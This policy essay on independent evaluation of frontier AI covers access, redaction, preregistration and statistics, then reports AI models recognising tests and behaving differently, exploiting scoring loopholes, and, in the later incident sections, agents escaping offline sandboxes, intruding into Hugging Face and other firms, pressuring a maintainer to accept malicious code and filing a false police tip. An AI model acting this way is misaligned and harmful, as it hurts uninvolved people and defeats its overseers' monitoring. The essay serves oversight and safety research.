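Evaluators' notes are sensitive because they may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Charnock and colleagues list several ways to protect them: evaluators can be required to write only on company devices, the developer's lawyers can review notes before they leave the building, or a third party can hold them in escrow. They also warn that giving the developer too much control over the notes can damage the evaluator's independence.

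It makes sense for the developer to own its code and logs, and for the evaluator to own its notes and conclusions, wherever they are stored. Neither side should be able to alter or delete the notes for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Another team could then use them to repeat the evaluation with the same access.

Developers may fear, with some reason, that a court will demand the evaluator's notes. An American federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The contract shouldn't let either side destroy notes to keep them out of court.

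### Who may redact, and who decides on publication

OpenAI gave METR different publication rights for two projects in the same summer. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests. For the investigation in August, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't public.

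Approval is the more dangerous of these powers, because a company can use it to stop publication altogether. But an unlimited right to redact can come close to a veto. The August report had one important protection, a statement at the top on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions. METR wrote that it hadn't, except where noted. For instance, OpenAI had limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

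OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR admitted that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but no redaction clause can remove the pressure while developers are free not to invite investigators again.

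By mid-September, the heads of both companies had promised more. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. Under his proposal, a developer could redact information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

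Disputes soon followed about what evaluators could publish. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Almost everything about the speed of a company's research is commercially sensitive, so redactions can leave a report on that subject nearly empty, even when the permitted reasons for redacting are as few as Amodei's.

Critics objected to OpenAI's terms for both access and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of four assessors in November but argued that their terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is especially damaging because nobody outside can test those models.

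Charnock and colleagues discuss a weaker arrangement for reluctant developers, an exit clause that would let them block the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to try a first assessment. But if companies used the clause mainly to hide bad results, readers would learn to treat a missing report as bad news, and the clause would stop protecting the companies that used it. The clause would also make it impossible to learn from the worst cases.

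A better publication clause would give the developer two weeks to point out factual errors and request redactions, each for a reason on an agreed list. The evaluator would have the final say over everything else, and would mark each redaction, give the reason, and state whether the missing material affects a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports of this kind at least every quarter. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others.

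### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. An evaluator who works at several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Someone with grey-box access can use the model's probabilities to work out details of its size and design, and someone with an unrestricted version could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators can also be hacked. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

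The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but only "in appropriate contexts" and with proper security. The question is whether security requires developers to keep evaluators out or only to control how they work.

Other industries mostly control how inspectors work. The European Central Bank's inspectors have lockable offices inside the banks they examine, and can read the relevant systems but not change them. In American patent cases, outside experts may read a company's source code on a secured computer, but they can't take copies away, and every inspection is logged. Working on the premises also removes some of the danger, because the developer doesn't have to send passwords or files over the internet.

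Vetting evaluators and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor also help. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be free to join a rival immediately, so an evaluator bound by a waiting period could be the smaller risk in that respect.

A developer can also misuse these controls, for example by insisting that a manager sit in on every interview or by taking a month to vet each new evaluator. Contracts should therefore set deadlines for vetting and guarantee some private interviews. A few secrets, such as the full details of a weapons test, will still be too sensitive to show a whole team. The developer can usually show them to one or two vetted specialists, who can tell the others whether the evidence supports the claim.

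### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have had to host embedded evaluators for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, as Charnock and colleagues note. Federal regulations give inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, as long as they follow security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years.

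Resident inspectors report to one of the commission's regional offices, and the commission publishes their inspection reports. The plant's managers hear about the findings and can dispute them, but they can't end an inspector's assignment or choose a replacement. An embedded AI evaluator may work on site in a similar way, but under a contract that the developer can decline to renew.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in some ways. A reactor changes slowly, and what an inspector learns at one plant is worth little to another. A frontier developer may change its models and safeguards every few weeks, and details of those changes would be very valuable to its rivals. An AI version of the scheme would therefore need more frequent reports and stricter confidentiality. Legislators could still copy the reporting line by making evaluators answer to a public body with a legal right to place them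 in the company.

American meat inspection has an even stronger guarantee of access. Nobody may slaughter an animal for human food without a federal inspector present, so a company that locked out its inspector would have to stop production. A law could similarly require an AI developer to pause a risky internal project if it refused an evaluator access. Pauses would be expensive for developers if evaluators were scarce or slow, so the rule would make sense only for the most dangerous work.

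### Taking part without being in control

Evaluators with good access can still depend on their host for everything they need. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's design (what to test and how to judge the results) from authority over its infrastructure (computing power, data, funding and access to models).

Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the work but didn't control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The joint tests divided the work in a similar way. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its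 main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

The sample is small and comes from public documents, which may leave out some of what people did. The main finding is also partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But they have identified a practical question that any evaluator can ask before signing a contract, which is whether the work could continue if the host withdrew its help.

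In its investigation at OpenAI, METR chose its own methods, but OpenAI provided the transcripts, the analysis model and the computing credits, and had to agree to the questions. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, but they consider credits from a provider to give the evaluator only partial control. The large donations METR receives therefore help, but it can't use them to buy access to a model that only OpenAI has. An evaluator's contract can reduce this dependence by guaranteeing a fixed amount of computing power and data that the developer can't withdraw during the work, and the right to repeat important tests later.

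### Researchers nobody invited

Many researchers test AI systems without a contract, using the public product like any other customer. A developer that dislikes their work may close their accounts or threaten to sue. A safe harbour protects them if they act in good faith. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account closures.

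The idea of legal protection for researchers comes from computer security. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, recommends that organisations publish a policy that treats good-faith research into flaws in their systems as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. An AI developer could make the same promise to researchers who leave other people's data alone, report serious flaws privately, and wait an agreed time, such as 90 days, before publishing details.

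A developer can't make promises on behalf of prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test might reach. It also can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal, because both may ask the model for help with a dangerous pathogen. For the riskiest subjects, researchers could register first with a university or another trusted body that would vouch for them. Less dangerous work, such as testing whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, shouldn't need registration.

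Invited evaluators need legal protection too. Their contract should protect them when they test within the agreed scope and report through the agreed process, and it should preserve any whistleblowing rights they have. But safe harbours matter most for outsiders the company hasn't invited, who have no invitation to lose and so less reason to soften their criticism. They can't see internal systems, but they can check whether the public product behaves as an official evaluator has reported.

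### When a developer refuses a request

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant requests for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share with the evaluator. The contract should name the person who can refuse requests. Otherwise, a request may go unanswered until the evaluator's time runs out.

Suppose a developer claims to monitor at least 95% of the work its internal AI agents do. An embedded evaluator asks for all the agents' activity logs. The developer hands over logs for 80% of the activity but withholds the other 20%, which comes from a team working on a secret training method.

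When the developer refuses a request, the evaluator records the date, the request, the claim it relates to, the name of the person who refused, the reason, and the share of activity affected. The developer can add a reply but can't delete anything. The evaluator has logs for 80% of the activity and finds that the developer monitored 99% of that, or 79.2% of the total. The true figure could be anywhere from 79.2%, if the developer monitored none of the withheld activity, to 99.2%, if it monitored all of it, so the evaluator can't confirm the claim.

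The evaluator appeals to the senior employee responsible for safety, who has three working days to answer and upholds the refusal. The next appeal goes to a board committee, which has ten working days. The evaluator offers a compromise under which nobody from outside will read the logs. It will write a program that only counts monitored and unmonitored activity, and one of the developer's engineers will run the program in a controlled room while the evaluator watches.

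The committee accepts this for half of the withheld logs and lets the secret team choose which half. The program finds that the developer monitored 90% of the activity in that half. This raises the minimum for the whole company to 88.2% and lowers the maximum to 98.2%, so the claim of 95% is still unproven. The evaluator can't assume that the remaining logs are similar, because the team chose which logs to hold back.

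The committee could have settled the matter while revealing less, by letting the program count a random sample of a few thousand entries from all the withheld logs. If the result had again been 90%, the estimate for the whole company would have been 97.2%, with a small margin of error, which would have supported the developer's claim.

The evaluator reports that the developer monitored at least 88% of the activity, that the evidence is insufficient to support the claim of 95%, and that the developer withheld logs covering a tenth of the total to protect a trade secret. The developer may redact the team's name and any hint of its training method, but the contract bars it from redacting its refusal to share the logs or the effect of that refusal on the conclusion.

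## Making the methods open to review

An evaluator with full access and the right to publish can still be wrong. Other experts can find the mistake only if the evaluator keeps a record they can follow from the original question to the conclusion.

Three guides describe what evaluators should record about their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It was developed after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests of language models. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed it in July 2026. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) advises outsiders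 who test frontier models.

### What to write down

Before evaluators test whether a model can solve practical problems in making a biological weapon, they should write down the exact question and the result that would change a decision. For example, their plan might say that the developer must add safeguards before release if the model solves at least 30% of the tasks. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer whose model scores 35% can decide that the danger starts at 40%. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability.

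Reviewers also need to know the exact model version and its settings, including which safeguards were on, which tools the model could use and how long it could reason. A product name isn't enough. The International Network warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money.

Evaluators record how many tasks there were, what form they took, who wrote them and how their quality was checked. They should also publish at least one example with the model's answer. Faulty tasks are common, according to OpenAI. A necessary file may be missing, or the marking scheme may include a requirement that wasn't in the question.

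The record should show how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's ability. When the AI Security Institute raised the token budget for a set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI, which cites this case, recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Evaluators usually try many prompts and settings before the final test. If they keep adjusting the prompts until the model does well on particular tasks, its score on those tasks will overstate its ability. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks for early exploration, 70% to 80% of the total for adjusting the set-up, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. Under them, an evaluator who wanted 40 final tasks would need about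 130 to 200 in total. The evaluator should also record the settings it abandoned.

After the run, evaluators keep everything they sent the model, everything it produced and every action it took, because an average score can hide the fact that the model misread half the questions. The scoring rules belong with this record, along with a note of who or what applied them and how often two graders agreed.

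Excluding some of a model's successes can change its result substantially. METR measures models partly by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can complete. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Readers need both figures because they may disagree about what counts as a loophole.

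Evaluators should record deviations from the plan in the same way. A deviation may be justified, for example when a task turns out to be impossible, but readers need to know the reason, the date and whether the evaluators had already seen the results.

Finally, the evaluators explain how they drew their conclusion from the numbers. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to say what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, describe notable disagreements about what the results mean, and state how much time people had to interpret the results before release. Kalkar and colleagues would also have reports list everything the review left out and explain how each omission limits the finding.

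### Where the guides differ

The guides agree on most of this, but each has gaps. McCaslin and colleagues deal best with the first and last steps. The International Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still draw a careless conclusion from a well-run test. OpenAI wants reports to state what kind of claim a test supports, but doesn't call for a decision threshold.

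They also differ on how much evaluators should settle before testing. The network calls preregistration best practice. Under its strict definition, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start setting up the model for testing. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state what would falsify their conclusions and whether the evaluators preregistered this. OpenAI doesn't mention preregistration.

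OpenAI gives the most help with AI agents, whose performance depends heavily on the software around them. It asks people who test its models' capabilities to include a run through Codex, its own programming tool. Codex is a sensible baseline because many customers use it, but evaluators must be free to use other software too. The network's document leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. Its members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. Evaluators therefore have the least guidance on testing whether an AI system will misbehave when it acts on its own.

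A legislator could combine McCaslin and colleagues' rules on thresholds and conclusions, the network's rules on logs and OpenAI's rules on agents. This would produce better reports but wouldn't guarantee better tests, because a developer could perfectly describe a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard covers only the quality of reporting.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Far fewer treatments succeeded in large heart-disease trials after researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), covers 55 trials funded by an American government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

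A trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. Researchers who can choose the main outcome after the trial have several chances to find one that improved by luck. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and under the old rules a few of them might have reported that benefit as their main result.

This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the drop came from registration and how much from other changes, because researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved by 2000, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo hadn't changed and that industry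 funding made no difference to the results.

AI evaluators have even more freedom than those researchers, because they can often rerun a test in an afternoon with different prompts, tools or scoring rules. Legislators could require them to file a dated plan with a government institute or another third party before they receive the model. The plan would state one main result they will report, how they will calculate it and what they will conclude from it. It could stay sealed if it described dangerous tasks.

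A fixed plan needn't stop evaluators from investigating abilities nobody predicted, though some will object that it would. They can explore as much as they like if they label those findings as exploratory and, ideally, confirm them on new tasks. Time is a bigger problem, since developers have sometimes given evaluators less than a week. Evaluators could avoid most of the planning work by reusing a standard plan and changing a page or two for each model.

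### Eight successes in forty tasks

Suppose the plan sets a danger threshold of 30%, and the model solves eight of 40 tasks, or 20%. Forty tasks are a small sample of all the problems an attacker might face. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true success rates that fit the result) runs from about 10% to 35%, so the test hasn't ruled out a true rate of 30%.

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that almost all evaluations report such intervals. A cautious plan would clear the model only if the whole interval fell below the threshold. With 40 tasks, the model could solve no more than six and still be cleared. With 100 tasks, it could solve 20, because the interval would narrow to 13–29%.

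The verdict can also depend on which test the evaluators decide to report. Suppose they try five set-ups.

| Set-up | Score | Compared with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one attempt at each task | 8 of 40 (20%) | Below |
| The same, leaving out ten tasks the model refused to attempt | 8 of 30 (27%) | Below |
| Plain prompt plus software tools | 11 of 40 (28%) | Below |
| Tools and ten times the computing budget | 14 of 40 (35%) | Above |
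| The same, minus four successes that reviewers consider cheating | 10 of 40 (25%) | Below |

An evaluator could defend any of these choices. One who favored releasing the model could report the first result, and one who opposed it could report the fourth, without either inventing a number. All five intervals include 30%, so an honest evaluator would report that the question is still open.

Chance can make a model look less capable than it is, especially when evaluators report only their lowest score. A model with a true success rate of 30% would solve eight or fewer of 40 tasks (20%) about 11% of the time. If evaluators ran five separate tests of 40 tasks each and reported only the lowest score, they would report a result that low about 44% of the time.

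Evaluators should therefore name one set-up in the plan as the main test and define what counts as cheating. For a claim about dangerous abilities, the main test should usually use the strongest set-up a capable attacker could afford. Evaluators should still report the results from the other set-ups, because a large difference might show a developer, for example, that the model becomes dangerous only when it has a particular tool.

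### Competent evaluators and valid methods

Confidence intervals account for chance, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing. Even skilled, honest evaluators can run such a test correctly and document it fully.

Courts relied on forensic methods for decades before American scientific bodies reviewed whether those methods worked. In 2009, the National Research Council reported that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology distinguished between whether studies had shown that a method could give accurate, repeatable answers and whether a particular examiner had applied it properly.

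Bite-mark analysis failed on the first question. Its practitioners were trained and highly experienced, but they couldn't consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. Fingerprint analysis passed, though with more errors than jurors might expect. One study suggested that false matches could be as frequent as one in 306 cases, and another, one in 18. The council concluded that experience, accreditation and codes of ethics can't replace evidence that a method is accurate. The Justice Department disagreed with parts of the report, partly because it thought the council had been too narrow about which studies counted as evidence.

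The distinction between approving evaluators and validating their methods matters for AI because regulators will find approval easier. A licence might show that a firm is honest, independent and well trained, but not that its biology questions measure the ability to make a weapon.

Forensic researchers can test examiners on fingerprints whose source they already know. AI researchers could do something similar by training a few models to have a hidden ability, mixing them with ordinary models, and counting how many the evaluators find without being told which are which. These studies would provide less evidence about whether high scores predict real attacks, because nobody can ethically let volunteers build a biological weapon. Evaluators can use harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, but they should state in their reports that predicting real attacks from the results is a judgment.

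### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that people are losing some of their ability to oversee AI systems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of this is happening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

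Models are good at telling tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both. Shown one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what people usually worry about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description shifted its success rate in the opposite direction from a wrong one.

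A newer model may respond to a smaller hint. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, describes adding one line to a task to say that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the line, down from 34% without it. The previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the work, which took a couple of days and covered one task, very tentative. The result may also fit OpenAI's finding, because the line revealed roughly what the test was measuring.

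Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evaluation Differential* how a safety claim can be reversed when a model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit for real use is 10%, so it seems to pass. If other evidence suggests that it schemes 20 percentage points more often when it doesn't think it is being tested, its rate in real use would be 25%. Evaluators can't discover this by repeating the same test or averaging results from different settings. They have to give the model the same tasks in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use, and report the results separately.

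If a model does something dangerous in a test, it has the ability to do it, whether or not it recognised the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that recognises the test is much weaker evidence.

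Developers have begun to report how often their models recognise tests, but readers also need to know how much this affects the models' behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and let this influence a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little idea of how the model's behaviour had changed, or even whether it had become better or worse. Without this information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the results slightly or ignore them.

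Measurements of whether a model suspects it is being tested can also be unreliable. Evaluators often search a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without showing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Li and colleagues found that the choice of sample conversations could change which models looked best at spotting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

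Evaluators should report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, how they looked for them, and whether its behaviour changed when they made the test more or less obvious. If they can't find out, they should narrow the claim or refuse to make it. One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment for this reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Regulators should accept such a refusal as a proper result and shouldn't let the developer treat it as a pass.

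### When AI systems do the evaluating

Evaluators increasingly use AI systems to score answers and search through logs, because people can't read everything. These systems' mistakes can take time to catch, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI.

Those mistakes don't always average out. ISED gives the example of an AI judge that counts how often a model refuses to answer. If the judge regularly mistakes one kind of reply for a refusal, its count will be too high no matter how many answers it marks.

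For now, people rather than AI systems should decide whether the evidence supports a safety claim. When an AI system marks answers against a detailed scheme, people can at least compare its marks with their own. Deciding whether a safety claim is supported is a broader judgment, and auditors have no marking scheme to check it against.

Evaluators should disclose which AI systems and versions they used, what instructions they gave them, and which parts of the work they used them for. They should be especially open about using a model to judge itself or a closely related model. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of a risk assessment about Claude models. Such a review might find real errors, but nobody should count it as independent.

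People also need to check samples of the AI's work. The International Network recommends comparing an AI judge's scores with human scores on a representative sample. The AI Security Institute checked its automated cheating monitor in a similar way. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor could still miss some cases, the institute reported the amount of cheating it found as a minimum.

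A sample should include work in which the AI found nothing. Suppose an AI system reads 1,300 transcripts and flags 100 as suspicious. People read all 100, plus a random 200 of the other 1,200, and find nothing suspicious in those 200. They can then be about 95% confident that the AI missed no more than 16 suspicious transcripts in total. That may be good enough for estimating how often an agent cuts corners. It is not good enough if a single missed transcript could show an agent trying to copy its own weights, and people should then read more of the unflagged transcripts or search in another way.

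The evaluators should state in the plan how many errors they will tolerate in the sample and what they will do if they find more, such as rescoring everything by hand. A named person should then sign the conclusion to confirm that they have read enough of the original evidence to defend the conclusion without relying on the AI's summary.

### Who can review secret methods

Evaluators can't publish everything in the record. A set of questions about making a pathogen might teach someone how to make one, and attackers could use a published method of defeating a model's safeguards. Harmless questions can also lose their value once published, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. Those models would then score well without having the ability the questions should measure.

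ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need full details of weaknesses to fix them. The developer shouldn't automatically see the test questions, since it has the most to gain from training on them.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the secret details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. The statement should be specific, because a general endorsement would be almost worthless. For example, the third party might report that two biologists read all 40 tasks, thought 36 tested relevant skills, rescored 15 of the answers and disagreed with one score. It should also report whether the evaluators followed the plan they filed beforehand.

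The reviewers need relevant expertise and permission to handle the material, and they shouldn't work for the developer or have helped design the test. Few people meet all these conditions. Government institutes are the obvious choice for weapons questions, since some of their staff can already see classified information. For less dangerous secrets, such as unpublished mathematics problems, another evaluator or a university team could review the test. If a government institute designed the test, an allied country's institute could review it.

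Outsiders often find faults that the people who wrote a test have missed, so evaluators should publish each part of the record by default and give a specific reason for anything they withhold. Avoiding embarrassment to themselves or the developer isn't a good reason. They can nearly always publish the number of tasks, the scores, the intervals, the model's settings and the reasons for exclusions without helping an attacker. For other details, the reviewer can ask whether publication would give a malicious reader something that isn't easy to find elsewhere, or ruin a test that evaluators need again.

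Nobody knows how many questions to keep secret. ISED thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to substantially reduce the problem, because developers can generate many similar training questions from a few published ones. An evaluator with 200 secret but harmless questions might publish ten as examples and show all 200 to a reviewer. Each year it could replace 50 of them and publish the old ones, so outsiders could eventually check its work. Questions about weapons would have to stay secret. If their reviewer and the evaluator disagreed about whether the test was sound, the public report should include that disagreement.

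## Preventing harm from the tests themselves

An evaluator can get the right answer about a model and still hurt someone in the process. In 2026, tests of AI agents reached software maintainers, companies and a police force that, unlike the volunteers whom drug trials sometimes injure, had not agreed to take part.

The danger comes from how evaluators measure dangerous abilities. To find out how well a model can hack, they switch off the safeguards used in the public version and give the model a difficult target, often a simulated network with hidden data to steal. If the model can also reach the real internet, it may look for the answer there.

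### The British institute's hacking test

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

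The agents did this between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, a general security alert flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its account on 4 August. The two then worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people noticing the problem rather than on any technical barrier.

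Much of the trouble came from decisions that AISI was slow to revisit as models improved. It had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by legitimate means.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

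OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. It had meant to keep the tests offline, but some agents got onto the internet to look for answers and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents also got into one account on each of four other services.

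OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents from getting into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Their staff repaired the affected service and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

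Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with OpenAI's own tests. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the next day the staff linked the intrusion to the tests. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. It later found that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had by then improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this estimate benefits from hindsight.

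### Anthropic's open connection and false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, although one carried on after recognising that its target was real. That model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another test, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

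The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified the three incidents by the next day. It sent notice to Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, but by 30 July had reached only two of the organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

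On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a milder group of cases. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data and run commands on other people's servers. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

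In one of these cases, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July, the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a made-up witness account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October.

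The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic was therefore right that the real-world impact was minimal, but that was because of the police website's spam filter. A false tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

### Rules for running a risky test

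AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Legislators could also require approval from someone outside the testing team. This approval should expire when the team switches to a more capable model, removes a safeguard or changes what the agent can access. Under this rule, AISI would have had to reconsider its earlier judgment about internet access before testing Mythos 5.

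If a test is supposed to be offline, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the agent starts. When two organisations share the work, one named person should be responsible for this check. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks of its connections could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Such checks might not have helped OpenAI, which had tested its environment but didn't know about the software flaws that its agents later found.

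So evaluators also need to supervise the test while it runs, mostly with software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

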